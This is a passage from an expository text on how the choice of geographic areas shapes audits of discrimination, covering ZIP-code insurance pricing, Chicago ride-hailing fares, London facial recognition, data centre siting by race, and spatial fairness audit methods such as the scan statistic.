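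Lynch (2017), in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible*, objected that ProPublica's study compared the losses of all drivers in a ZIP code with the price for one driver. Lynch was chief actuary at the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body. In his example, people who drive a lot cost $200 a year to insure, and those who drive a little cost $100. Everyone in one ZIP code drives a lot, and everyone in a mostly minority ZIP code drives a little. A fair insurer would charge a high-mileage customer $200 in both places. That price equals the average loss in the first ZIP code but is twice the average loss in the second, so the insurer would appear to overcharge the minority area.

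In a statement printed in Insurance Journal's *ProPublica, Consumer Reports Hit Back, Cite ‘Errors’ in Industry Criticism* (2017), the reporters replied that more than 40 other driver profiles gave consistent results. That doesn't answer the objection, because every profile used the same ZIP code averages. They had a better answer to another complaint, that one company's losses may differ from the state's figures. When they used Nationwide's own loss data for California, the gap at its subsidiary Allied rose from 14% to 21%.

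Lynch's argument implies that the study would overstate the disparity if drivers in minority ZIP codes drove less, or bought less cover, than drivers in white ZIP codes with the same average payout. California's loss data count only payouts up to the minimum level of cover, so differences in cover can't explain the gaps there.

Having few insured cars in an area could have a similar effect. In a rural Illinois ZIP code with 200 insured cars, a single $30,000 claim adds $50 per car per year to a three-year average. That would raise an area's average loss from $150 to $200, the level at which the study began to treat Illinois ZIP codes as risky. An insurer would be right to treat the claim as bad luck and keep prices low. The study would then compare that low price with the price in a city ZIP code where losses really are $200 every year.

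### When insurers draw the boundaries

In California, the insurers' own maps explained part of the disparity. If a ZIP code has too few claims for a reliable estimate, state rules let a company merge it with its neighbours. Suppose an insurer merges three rural ZIP codes that have equal numbers of cars and expected losses of $300, $150 and $150 per car, and prices all three on the average of $200. A city ZIP code with expected losses of $300 per car and plenty of claims is priced separately, on the full $300. If the rural area is mostly white and the city ZIP code mostly minority, drivers in the city pay 50% more than drivers in the rural ZIP code with the same expected losses.

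This is a zoning effect inside the pricing system, and it changes what customers pay. But the merger also overcharges drivers in the two safer rural ZIP codes. ProPublica's California ratios left out those two because they covered only ZIP codes with losses above $250 per car.

ProPublica's *California Regulators Require Auto Insurers To Adjust Rates* reports that the state insurance department found errors in how Nationwide and USAA applied the merging rule. The department made both companies change their rates and said this would largely remove the disparities. Nationwide denied any connection with the investigation, and USAA pointed out that the department had approved its earlier rates. Consumers Union (2017), the policy arm of Consumer Reports, wanted the department to also examine past rates, but the department decided not to.

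Since 1972 Illinois has required each insurer to charge one price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago. A comparison of the city's ZIP codes can therefore detect differences only in the property damage part of the liability quote. Even so, eight companies charged over 10% more in risky minority ZIP codes.

Later researchers have re-analysed the quotes, but with the same ZIP codes. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) shows that definitions matter in California, where only a third of the ZIP codes with more than 60% minority residents counted as "underserved", the category ProPublica had used. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) found that all 34 insurers in Illinois charged more in majority-minority ZIP codes, by $34 to $158 a year, after adjusting for average losses and for whether a ZIP code was in Chicago.

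Their figures also limit how much of the price gap sparse data could explain. Average quotes were about 35% higher in majority-minority ZIP codes, while average losses were only 12% higher. If prices rose in proportion to losses, a gap of 21% would remain. Averaging largely cancels out chance errors in individual ZIP codes, but it would not remove differences in the mix of drivers. Huang and Hooker also treat each ZIP code as an independent observation. If insurers price several ZIP codes together, the margins of error around the gaps are too narrow.

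An insurer might not price by ZIP code. Michigan banned the use of ZIP codes in car insurance pricing, but insurers could still price by territory, according to The Markup's *Michigan's Fair and Reasonable Reforms Allowed Car Insurers to Charge More* (2024). If those territories cut across ZIP codes, an audit by ZIP code would blend prices from different territories and probably understate the differences between them.

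### A better measure of risk in England and Wales

In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues at Britain's Financial Conduct Authority matched 6.1 million policies to Lower layer Super Output Areas by postcode. Unlike American auditors, they had both the premium and the insurer's own estimate of expected claims for each policy. That estimate reflects the driver and the car as well as the place, so using it largely avoids Lynch's objection.

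Most of the difference in premiums was associated with expected claims. In Luton, where 43% of residents belong to ethnic minorities, adjusting for expected claims, age, urban location and policy features reduced a gap of almost £300 to £28, on an average premium of £627. The full regression, in *Annexes for Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England*, suggests a somewhat larger remaining gap of about £46 in Luton. Its coefficient implies that a premium would be about 19% higher in an area with no white residents than in an otherwise similar all-white area.

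The adjustment's weakness is that it takes the insurers' estimates as given. If a company overestimates claims in minority areas, adjusting for its estimates removes the overcharge along with the justified difference. Barakov and colleagues compared expected with actual claims and found little sign of this. Expected claims exceeded actual claims by roughly the same number of pounds in most areas, and by a smaller percentage where the minority share was higher. However, 53% of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, so the researchers could not use them in the regression.

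Unlike the North Carolina study, this one had no record of each person's race, so it can't show whether insurers treat neighbours of different races differently. Its policies also came disproportionately from whiter areas. If policyholders had the same ethnic mix as their neighbours, 12.4% would belong to minorities, compared with 18.3% of the population. None of the listed robustness checks uses different areas.

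The American and British studies have opposite weaknesses. ProPublica's measure of risk was independent of any one insurer's model, but it averaged all the drivers in a ZIP code. The British measure was specific to each policy, but the companies under examination supplied it.

### Trips with two ends

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report every trip, with its fare, pick-up point and drop-off point. The records begin in November 2018, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) puts the total at about 200 million trips. Pandey and Caliskan (2021) matched these fares to tract demographics and found higher prices in non-white and poor neighbourhoods.

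Visitors can create a price gap that residents never face, because passengers may live at neither end of a trip. Suppose a mostly Latino tract has a street of popular restaurants. On weekend evenings, visitors take 900 trips home at the busy rate of $3 a mile, while residents take 100 trips at $2. The average rate for pick-ups in the tract is $2.90 a mile. Residents would appear to pay 45% more than people in a quiet tract where the rate is $2, although they pay the same.

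Visitors can also hide a gap between residents of different tracts. If residents of one tract pay 40 cents a mile more than residents of another, but half the passengers picked up in each are visitors who pay the same everywhere, the tract averages differ by only 20 cents. A partial check is to look only at weekday morning pick-ups in residential tracts, when more of the passengers are probably leaving home.

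Privacy rules add a second problem. The city rounds times to the nearest 15 minutes and normally gives each location as a tract. If a combination of tract and time is rare, it gives only the community area, one of 77 larger districts. Rare combinations are most likely in quiet tracts at quiet times. Suppose a quiet tract has 100 trips, and 60 of those made at ordinary times lose their tract code:

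| | Trips at ordinary times ($2 a mile) | Trips at busy times ($3 a mile) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips | 80 | 20 | $2.20 |
| Trips with a tract code | 20 | 20 | $2.50 |

A busier tract with the same fares and mix of times keeps all its codes and averages $2.20. An auditor who drops the trips without a code would conclude that people in the quiet tract pay 14% more. If quiet tracts have more poor or Black residents, the audit will show a disparity that comes from the privacy rule, not from the company's prices.

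Using community areas for every trip would restore the trips that lack tract codes, but it would also hide differences between tracts within each area. Re-running the comparison both ways would at least show how much the missing codes matter.

### Cameras and passers-by

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to compare passers-by with a watchlist of people it is looking for. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year took place* (2025) reports that more than half of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas where the share of Black residents was above the city's average of about 13.5% in the 2021 census. These areas include Thornton Heath in Croydon (40.1%) and Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%). The London Assembly (2026) repeated the finding when its member Zoë Garbett called for a pause in the technology's expansion.

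How significant "more than half" is depends on what share of London's areas are above the average. If 40% are, choosing areas at random would put about 72 of the 180 deployments there, compared with at least 91 in the finding. Counting deployments also gives a quiet street the same weight as a crowded one.

The cameras also scan people who live elsewhere, which is a larger difficulty. In 2012 the geographer Mei-Po Kwan named this the uncertain geographic context problem. People may encounter the thing under study outside the area where they live, and researchers often don't know where or for how long. The car parks in Farmers Branch and the restaurants in the Chicago example raise the same problem. Unlike with the modifiable areal unit problem, better boundaries don't solve this one, because an auditor with an ideal map of neighbourhoods could still attach the wrong people to each one.

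Suppose 40% of the people passing a camera live nearby, in an area where 40% of residents are Black, and the rest come from parts of London where 15% of residents are Black. Then 25% of the people passing the camera are Black, so the figure for local residents overstates how much the deployment affects Black Londoners. In a shopping district with few Black residents, the local figure understates the effect.

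The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot of fixed facial recognition cameras in Croydon, where councillors had complained of over-policing of Black communities, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon*. In the next stage of the programme, the force plans to install the cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Met Police to roll out permanent static facial recognition cameras*. Many of the people there are commuters, shoppers and tourists.

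Suppose existing cameras make 500,000 face scans a year, 25% of them of Black people, and the West End cameras add 2 million, 15% of them of Black people. If few Black people live in the West End, the expansion will reduce the proportion of cameras in areas with an above-average Black population. An audit based on each area's residents would record this as an improvement, even though annual scans of Black people would rise from 125,000 to 425,000. Data on people's movements could help show who walks past each camera.

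The police defend the technology by citing its results. They reported 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, none of them after a false alert, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. In April 2026 the High Court found the force's policy compatible with human rights law, but an appeal is planned. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces and 1,010 arrests in 2025, or about three arrests per 10,000 faces.

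Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. To judge that figure, an auditor needs to know who passed the cameras, but can try several possibilities. This table gives the probability that at least eight of ten false alerts would involve Black people if the system were equally likely to flag anyone:

| Black share of the people scanned | Probability |
|---|---|
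| 13.5%, as in London's population | About 4 in a million |
| 40%, as among Thornton Heath's residents | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation unless about half of the people scanned were Black. False matches usually involve people who resemble someone on the watchlist, so a watchlist with many Black people on it could produce the same pattern even if the software recognised Black faces as well as others.

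## Why studies of data centres and race disagree

Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, are easier to match to residents than street cameras are, because they stay in one place and the people who hear their fans or breathe their generators' exhaust mostly live nearby. But two national studies from 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the race of those neighbours.

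In November, the Multiracial Democracy Project published *Redlining in the Age of AI* (2026), by researchers at George Washington University and American University. Gault (2026) reports its main results in *Black Neighborhoods Are Twice as Likely To House a Data Center*. Compared with white tracts in the same state, the odds of hosting a data centre were 2.2 times as high in majority-Black tracts, 2.6 times as high in majority-Hispanic tracts and 4.2 times as high in majority-Asian tracts.

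In May 2026, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber concluded in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* that data centres are not systematically built in census tracts with lower incomes, more poverty or a smaller share of white residents.

| | Multiracial Democracy Project | Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 5,291 data centres | 5,105 campuses, including announced ones |
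| Tracts | About 81,000 | About 85,000 |
| Comparison | Tracts in the same state | All other tracts in the country |
| Main result | Odds of hosting a data centre | Average characteristics of host tracts |
| Adjustments | Income, education, land costs, power lines and others | None |

Both studies used tracts, so the choice of unit can't explain the disagreement on its own. Almost everything else differs.

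### Older sites and planned sites

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues sorted data centres by the year they opened or are due to open. Their own figures show a racial gap for the older ones:

| Tracts with data centres opening in | Number of tracts | Non-Hispanic white | Rural residents | Median income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2023 | 728 | 50% | 8% | $95,216 |
| 2024–2025 | 142 | 55% | 22% | $112,908 |
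| 2026–2030 (planned) | 705 | 60% | 41% | $91,608 |
| Other tracts | About 84,000 | 58% | 22–23% | About $85,700 |

The gap of eight percentage points for 2010–2023 is about nine times its standard error. The paper downplays it partly because the difference isn't significant in many individual years. But 728 tracts over 14 years is an average of 52 a year, which gives each year's estimate a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. With samples that small, a steady gap of eight points would not be statistically significant in roughly one year out of three.

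The gap reverses for planned sites because developers are shifting construction to rural areas. Seets and Radde (2026) found in *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* that 87% of operating data centres are in urban areas, while 67% of planned ones are in rural areas.

Planned sites also make up most of the data centres in the May study. About seven data centres a month opened between 2010 and 2025, and companies have announced about 65 a month for 2026 to 2030, for totals of roughly 1,300 openings and 3,900 plans. The planned sites are more clustered, averaging more than five per host tract, compared with fewer than two for the sites of 2010–2023. Counting each host tract once gives an average white share of 55% over all three periods, three points below other tracts. Counting each campus once raises the average to 58% and closes the gap, assuming each campus's tract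 has the average white share for its period.

The two-point gap for planned sites is less certain than the paper's p-value of 0.009 implies, because that value treats every tract as independent evidence. Seets and Radde found that nine in ten data centres are within five miles of another, which means many host tracts are neighbours and probably resemble each other. If this resemblance doubled the standard error, the gap for older sites would still be significant, but the gap for planned sites would not.

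Many of the planned data centres will also never be built. If companies built them all, data centres would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, more than three times the 606 that the consultancy McKinsey projects. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues call their figure an outer bound, and assume that the sites companies do build will be in similar places to the ones they announced.

ABC News' *Data Centers Flood Black Communities Without Residents Having a Say* (2026) cites Harvard research on how local governments approve data centres. Communities that had a public hearing before construction were nearly 80% white on average, and those that had none were roughly 60% people of colour. Officials blocked 66% of projects with a hearing and approved 80% of those without one.

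Suppose half of 100 proposals get a hearing. The communities facing a proposal are then 60% white on average, the same as the tracts with planned sites. At the Harvard rates, 17 projects with a hearing and 40 without one go ahead, and the communities that end up with a data centre are 52% white on average. The hearing itself may not stop projects, since hearings may be more common where residents have already organised. Either way, a list of announced projects could make the communities that will host data centres look whiter than they will be.

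### An average and an odds ratio

An eight-point difference in white share sounds much smaller than a doubling of the odds, but the two can describe the same pattern. Suppose a country has 10,000 tracts of two kinds:

| | Tracts | White share | Tracts with a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly white | 6,600 | 75% | 132 (2%) |
| Mostly non-white | 3,400 | 25% | 136 (4%) |

The average white share is 50% in host tracts and 58% elsewhere, exactly as in the May study's figures for 2010–2023. The odds ratio is

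$$\frac{0.04/0.96}{0.02/0.98} = 2.04.$$

Real tracts vary more than these two kinds do. With a more realistic spread, the same eight points would correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.8, so the two studies roughly agree for data centres that opened before 2024.

Odds ratios can exaggerate a difference in probabilities, but not by much here. Even if each of the 5,291 data centres were in a different tract, only 6.5% of tracts would host one. When an outcome is that rare, odds and probabilities are nearly the same, so Gault's headline, "twice as likely", is fair.

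White share also hides differences between the other groups. The odds for majority-Asian tracts are almost twice those for majority-Black tracts, which suggests that more than one process is involved. There are few majority-Asian tracts, and many are close to the technology industry. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine*, a summary of a study in *Nature Cities*, counts 130 data centres in the San Jose metropolitan area. The figure of 4.2 for majority-Asian tracts may therefore reflect conditions in Silicon Valley more than what developers do elsewhere.

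### Server rooms and giant campuses

A count of data centres gives a few floors of servers in an office block the same weight as a campus that draws as much power as a city. Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions* distinguishes colocation centres, which lease server space to many firms, from hyperscale centres, which companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own. According to Gault, the November study found that most hyperscale sites are in white rural communities. The racial gap in the study's total must therefore come mainly from smaller facilities.

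Hyperscale sites are a small part of any count of data centres. *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a Harvard-led team identified 403 of them from satellite images, while Seets and Radde's source lists just over 3,000 operating data centres of all kinds. But the 403 used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, more than a third of the 230 that Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimate for all data centres in 2025 under their main assumption.

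Weighting data centres by power can reverse a result. Suppose a region has ten colocation centres of 20 megawatts each, in tracts that are 40% white, and two hyperscale centres of 300 megawatts each, in tracts that are 80% white. The average white share of the tracts is 47% if every centre counts equally, but 70% if centres are weighted by power.

Megawatts are a reasonable weight for strain on the local grid and perhaps for noise, though a small centre with old diesel generators next to a block of flats may do more harm than a large one in a field. Power figures are also hard to obtain. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues had them for only about half of their campuses and filled in the rest with averages, mostly for the same state and year, so a comparison weighted by megawatts would rely partly on those estimates.

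The type of data centre being built also differs between periods. The average capacity of a new data centre rose from 21 megawatts in 2010–2023 to around 100 in 2024–2030. If a study finds whiter host tracts after 2025, researchers can't tell whether developers changed where they build or started building a different type of data centre.

### Compared with which tracts?

The May study compared host tracts with every other tract in the country, including those in regions where nobody has proposed a data centre. The November study compared tracts within a state, which removes differences between states such as Virginia and Montana, but not those between a state's cities and its countryside.

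That difference could matter a great deal. Suppose that, within each part of a state, developers are equally likely to build in any tract:

| | Mostly non-white tracts | With a data centre | Mostly white tracts | With a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan area | 400 | 20 (5%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |
| Rest of the state | 100 | 1 (1%) | 900 | 9 (1%) |
| Whole state | 500 | 21 (4.2%) | 1,500 | 39 (2.6%) |

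Across the state, non-white tracts have 1.6 times the odds of hosting a data centre, although race makes no difference in either part.

The November study reports that its results hold even though data centres concentrate around metropolitan areas. Among the controls Gault lists, land costs capture some of the difference between urban and rural areas, but population captures very little because tracts are designed to have similar populations. Comparing each host tract only with others in its own metropolitan area would address the problem directly.

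Such a comparison would cover nearly all existing sites, because NYU Tandon reports that 97.5% of 4,283 data centres are in metropolitan or micropolitan areas. Its conclusion that "the cloud lives downtown" overstates this finding. These areas consist of whole counties, including farmland, so a data centre in a field can count as metropolitan. The Census Bureau's urban and rural categories follow settlement much more closely, which is how Seets and Radde can classify 13% of operating centres as rural.

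The right comparison depends on the complaint. A group that accuses developers of passing over white suburbs needs a comparison within metropolitan areas. If the complaint is that Black Americans live near more data centres than white Americans do, the national figures are the right comparison, whether the cause is race or city life.

### Adjusting for income and power lines

Adjusting for income probably widens the racial gap for data centres, although it usually shrinks such gaps because the places that fare badly tend to be both poorer and less white. In the May study, the tracts that gained a data centre in 2010–2023 had a median income about $9,600 higher than other tracts, and richer tracts are usually whiter. If white share typically rises by three points for every $10,000 of income, these tracts should have been about 61% white, and the gap between expected and actual white share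 is 11 points instead of the unadjusted 8. Because the May study made no adjustments, the gap may look smaller there than it would have in the November study.

(The May paper credits its income and poverty figures to the 2020 census, which didn't ask about either. They presumably come from the ACS, with its sampling errors.)

Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and Gault reports the researchers' view that utilities often built transmission lines through majority-Black neighbourhoods. Adjusting for the distance to a line compares Black and white tracts that are equally close to one, which is a sensible test of whether developers treat the two differently today. But it also removes any part of the gap that comes from past decisions about where to put the lines, and that part still affects the people living next to a data centre.

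The November study found that racial gaps persisted after these adjustments. Dhanaraj Thakur, a co-author, still doubted that developers choose communities of colour deliberately, and attributed the pattern to how closely race is tied to the other factors that decide a location. Zoning is a likely factor. If cities have zoned more industrial land near Black neighbourhoods, a developer who looks only for industrial plots will produce a racial gap that income, education and power lines don't explain.

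### The tract next door

Both studies used the host-area method, which treats residents of the tract containing a facility as exposed to it and everyone else as unexposed. This assumption fails for facilities near a tract boundary, and many are near one. In a square tract one mile wide, three-quarters of the land is within a quarter of a mile of the boundary. Industrial plots may be closer still, because they tend to line the highways and railways that boundaries follow.

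Suppose a data centre stands at the edge of a tract that is 80% white. Only 500 of the tract's residents live within half a mile of the data centre, compared with 3,000 residents of the tract across the road, which is 20% white. The host-area method counts this as a data centre in a mostly white neighbourhood, but if the nearby residents of each tract have the same racial mix as the whole tract, only 29% of the people within half a mile are white.

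Gault describes a data centre planned for Taylor, Texas, next to a Black neighbourhood, on land that a white family gave to the city for a park. If a tract boundary ran between the site and the neighbourhood, the host-area method would leave out the neighbourhood's residents.

Distance-based methods draw a circle around each facility instead. Let $n_i$ be the population of area $i$, $g_i$ the number of its residents who belong to a group, and $a_i$ the fraction of the area that counts as exposed. The group's share of the exposed population is

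$$\frac{\sum_i a_i g_i}{\sum_i a_i n_i}.$$

The methods differ only in how they set $a_i$:

| Method | Value of $a_i$ |
|---|---|
| Host-area | 1 if the area contains a facility, otherwise 0 |
| Areal containment | 1 if at least half of the area's land is inside a circle, otherwise 0 |
| Areal apportionment | The fraction of the area's land inside a circle |

Areal apportionment, like the land-weighted crosswalk for ZIP codes, assumes that people are spread evenly across each area. This hardly matters for city blocks, but in a large rural tract, a circle covering 1% of the land might include the only village or nobody at all.

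### The dispute over hazardous waste

Researchers have had this argument before, about hazardous waste. In 1987 the United Church of Christ's Commission for Racial Justice found that minorities made up an average of 24% of the population in ZIP codes with a commercial hazardous-waste facility and 12% in those without one. Its report became a founding document of the environmental justice movement.

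In 1994 Douglas Anderton and colleagues repeated the comparison with census tracts and found no significant difference in the Black share of residents. The smaller areas may not be the only reason for this result, because the researchers also changed the comparison group from the whole country to metropolitan areas that contained a facility. When they added the tracts surrounding each host tract, out to about two and a half miles, the Black share was higher than elsewhere.

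Paul Mohai and Robin Saha explained much of the conflict in 2006. They mapped the facilities precisely and found that about half were within a quarter of a mile of a tract boundary. Host tracts also varied greatly in size, so a resident of one could live next door to a facility or many miles away. Mohai and Saha found little racial disparity with the host-area method but a large one when they drew circles around the same facilities. In a 2007 report with Robert Bullard and Beverly Wright, they used the 2000 census and found that people of colour made up 56% of residents within three kilometres of a facility and 30% of residents farther away.

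The gap for data centres won't necessarily grow as it did for waste facilities. Many waste facilities stood on industrial land with minority neighbourhoods just across a boundary, but a hyperscale campus on farmland may have no neighbourhood within a mile. The waste research is more useful as a lesson in method. Anderton's team changed the areas and the comparison group together, and researchers took years to work out the effect of each change.

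### Within a mile of a data centre

Hampton and Nost (2025), in *Communities Close to EPA-Regulated Data Centers Face Heightened Air Pollution*, applied a distance-based method to 550 data centres that hold federal or state environmental permits. About 4 million people live within a mile of one of these sites. That is an average of at least 7,300 people per site, nearly twice the population of a typical tract, so counting only the residents of the tract that contains a data centre would often leave out many of the people who live near it.

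The block groups within that mile tended to have more people of colour than the national median, but not more people on low incomes. Their air was also dirtier than the national median. Within the same zone, people of colour were exposed to more fine particles, nitrogen dioxide and diesel soot than white people, although the difference was smaller when Hampton and Nost ranked each place against its own state.

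This agrees with the November study on race and with the May study on income. But it can't settle the dispute, because the 550 sites are less than a tenth of American data centres by Hampton and Nost's count, and including only sites that need a permit may over-represent those with larger generators. The national median is also a low benchmark. In five areas with non-white shares of 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%, the median is 30% and the average is 40%, so an area at 35% is above the median but below the average.

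The pollution figures describe the air near data centres from all sources, including traffic, as Hampton and Nost note. Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Boom Risks Health of Already Vulnerable Communities* laid data centre locations over California's map of pollution and health risks and found that the clusters matched areas with poor health indicators. Neither analysis shows how much the data centres contributed to the dirty air or poor health nearby.

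Using a circle also means choosing a radius instead of boundaries. One mile may be about right for generator exhaust but too far for noise. At five miles, according to Seets and Radde, 38% of Americans live near an operating data centre, and a group that large can't differ much from the country as a whole. No radius around a data centre captures the pollution from the power stations that supply it, which may be in another state. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues estimated the monetary cost of that pollution but didn't identify who breathes it.

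Studies of the largest sites should measure distance from the edge of the campus. A campus of 2,000 acres covers about 3.1 square miles, roughly the area of a circle with a one-mile radius, so a one-mile circle drawn around its centre would contain mostly the campus itself.

### A re-analysis that could settle it

The way to separate these explanations is to take one list of sites, with coordinates, opening dates, types and capacities, and change one choice at a time. Each explanation predicts something different:

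| Explanation | Re-analysis | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Calculate the odds separately for operating and planned sites of the same type | Well above 1 for operating sites, close to 1 or below for planned ones |
| Facility type | Separate colocation from hyperscale within each period | Each type keeps its own pattern in both periods |
| Comparison group | Compare tracts within the same metropolitan area | The odds fall towards 1 |
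| Adjustments | Add income, land costs and power lines one by one | The odds change sharply when one of them goes in |
| Summary measure | Calculate average shares and odds ratios from the same sites | Both show a gap of similar strength |
| Host-area method | Count residents within a mile of the fence | The racial mix changes although the sites do not |

Differences in period and facility type are together the most likely explanation, because the May study's own figures change direction between older and planned sites. No one has yet separated the two to see which matters more. Comparing tracts within metropolitan areas would be the best way to test whether the odds of 2.2 for majority-Black tracts reflect anything beyond the concentration of both data centres and Black Americans in cities.

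The lists of sites also need to be compared with care. Seets and Radde's source has about 1,600 planned sites, less than half the number implied by the May study's entry rates. Seets and Radde left out projects marked as cancelled or uncertain.

The date of the population data also affects the results. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used 2020 figures for every site, which is ten years late for a data centre that opened in 2010 and may be too early for one that opens in 2027. In Augusta, Georgia, officials authorised a 200-acre data centre in 2022 without a public hearing. ABC News reports that two-thirds of the people who have since moved into a new housing development nearby are Black. The 2020 census counted none of them there. Figures from before 2022 are appropriate for judging the officials' decision, but a study of who will live beside the data centre also needs to count the newcomers.

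## Audit methods that do not depend on one set of boundaries

An auditor who doesn't know which boundaries are right can repeat the analysis with many sets of boundaries, search for the areas where outcomes differ, or build new areas from existing ones. Computer scientists have developed several such methods since 2022. Most of these methods aim for what computer scientists call spatial fairness, meaning that a system should not discriminate by location. Geographers' older techniques start from census data instead. Both sets of methods address the modifiable areal unit problem (MAUP), in which results change with the boundaries.

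### Averaging over many maps

In *Fairness by “Where”* (2022), Xie, He and colleagues propose scoring a model on many partitions at once:

1. Lay a grid over the territory and calculate the model's accuracy in each cell.
2. Calculate how much accuracy varies between cells.
3. Repeat with other numbers of rows and columns, and average the results.

If partition $k$ has $m_k$ cells, cell $j$ has accuracy $y_{kj}$ and the average over cells is $\bar y_k$, the score over $K$ partitions is

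$$\text{MeanVar}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{j=1}^{m_k}(y_{kj}-\bar y_k)^2.$$

A score of zero means the model is equally accurate in every cell of every grid. The score is an average over the grids, so one misleading grid has little effect on it. The same formula works for approval rates.

The team used this idea to train a model that identifies crops in satellite images of California's Central Valley. They compared training against all 24 grids of up to five rows and five columns with training against single grids of four strips. On one version of their accuracy score, the many-grid method reduced the differences between cells, summed over all 24 grids, by 21%, while the single grids reduced them by less than 2%. On another version, the reductions were 39% for the many-grid method and 24–31% for single grids. The many-grid method hardly changed overall accuracy. A developer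 who makes a model fair on one map may therefore leave much of the unevenness that appears on other maps.

The score can be worse for a fair dataset than for an unfair one. *Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows this with two datasets of 10,000 outcomes each. In the fair one, every outcome had a 50% chance of being positive, and the locations were real places in Florida. In the unfair one, the locations were spread evenly over a rectangle, but the left half had twice as many positive outcomes as the right. Over 100 random grids, the fair dataset scored 0.0522 and the unfair one 0.0431, where a higher score indicates more unfairness.

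Cells with few outcomes cause this. If a cell contains $m$ outcomes, each with a 50% chance of being positive, its positive rate has a variance of $0.25/m$ by chance alone. Cells of about five outcomes each would produce a score of 0.0522. In the unfair dataset, the real difference between the halves (67% against 33%) contributes about 0.028, roughly two-thirds of the score, and chance contributes the rest. No cut-off can separate fair from unfair systems if the score depends this much on how people are spread over the map.

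An auditor could remove most of the chance variation by subtracting $y(1-y)/(m-1)$ from each cell's squared difference and leaving out cells with a single outcome. The corrected score would be close to zero for the fair dataset. It would still be one number for the whole territory, so it would not show where the problem lies.

In *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) raise two further objections to comparing accuracy across regions. Measuring accuracy requires the correct answer for each case, which an auditor of loans or fraud flags may never learn. Low accuracy in a region can also come from scarce local training data or mislabelled records, which they consider unrelated to fairness. But people in that region still get worse predictions, so an auditor should report the gap along with its likely cause.

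### Scanning for a region that stands out

Epidemiologists use the spatial scan statistic, which Martin Kulldorff published in 1997, to find clusters of disease. Sacharidis and colleagues use it to find regions where an algorithm's decisions differ from those elsewhere. It requires the location and outcome of every decision, plus a list of candidate regions, which may overlap and vary in size.

Suppose a lender receives $N$ applications and approves $A$ of them, and a candidate region $R$ contains $n$ applications and $a$ approvals. Let $\rho=A/N$ be the overall approval rate, $\rho_{in}=a/n$ the rate inside the region and $\rho_{out}=(A-a)/(N-n)$ the rate outside. The likelihood ratio compares how well two rates and one rate explain the data:

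$$\tau(R)=\frac{\rho_{in}^{\,a}(1-\rho_{in})^{n-a}\;\rho_{out}^{\,A-a}(1-\rho_{out})^{(N-n)-(A-a)}}{\rho^{A}(1-\rho)^{N-A}}.$$

The auditor calculates this for every candidate and keeps the largest value. The value is large only when the rates clearly differ and there are enough applications to make chance an unlikely explanation, so cells with few applications no longer dominate.

The largest of thousands of values will be high even if the lender is fair. To allow for this, the auditor runs a simulation:

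1. Keep every application where it is, but decide each one at random with approval probability $\rho$.
2. Calculate the likelihood ratio for every candidate region and record the largest.
3. Repeat, for example, 199 times.
4. Rank the real maximum among the simulated ones. If it is the highest of all 200, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

A low p-value is evidence that the system is unfair, although one sentence in the paper reverses this rule. Testing 5,000 cells separately at the 0.5% level would flag about 25 of them by chance. Comparing the maximum test statistic with simulated maximums keeps the probability of any false alarm at 0.5%.

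The researchers tested the method on 206,418 mortgage applications to Bank of America in 2021, of which the bank approved 62%. On a grid of 100 by 50 cells, they found 59 cells with significantly different approval rates. The strongest was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications. Its likelihood ratio had a logarithm of about 1,000, far above the significance threshold of 9.6. The averaging method instead picked out 50 sparse cells that contained only refusals, the largest of them a cell in Iowa with five. By the formula, five refusals and no approvals give a logarithm of about 4.8, well short of the threshold. (The paper prints 0.96, which is the value for a single refusal.)

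They then dropped the grid and scanned 2,000 overlapping squares with sides of roughly 10 to 200 kilometres. They found 700 significant squares and reduced these to 28 that did not overlap. In a second test, the researchers trained a model to predict whether crimes in Los Angeles were serious. It recognised 58% of serious crimes across the city, but only 51% of the almost 3,000 serious crimes in a part of Hollywood.

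The mortgage test still depended partly on tract boundaries. The public records give only the applicant's tract, so the researchers placed every application at the tract's centre. An application from the edge of a large rural tract could therefore be mapped many miles from its true location. The scan can combine tracts in many ways, but it can't detect differences within a single tract.

The test also finds differences too small to matter. In the mortgage data, a region with 20,000 applications would exceed the threshold if its approval rate differed from the rate elsewhere by about 1.6 percentage points. An auditor should report the size of each gap along with its significance.

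A significant region does not show that the lender used location either, because the test does not account for applicants' incomes or debts. The simulation also treats each application as an independent draw. But if a factory closes, many people in the same district may lose their jobs and be refused mortgages, creating a cluster of refusals. *Detecting Bias in the Presence of Spatial Autocorrelation* (2021) warns that a shared spatial factor like this can distort the measured link between a demographic characteristic and an outcome, and proposes tests that account for such factors.

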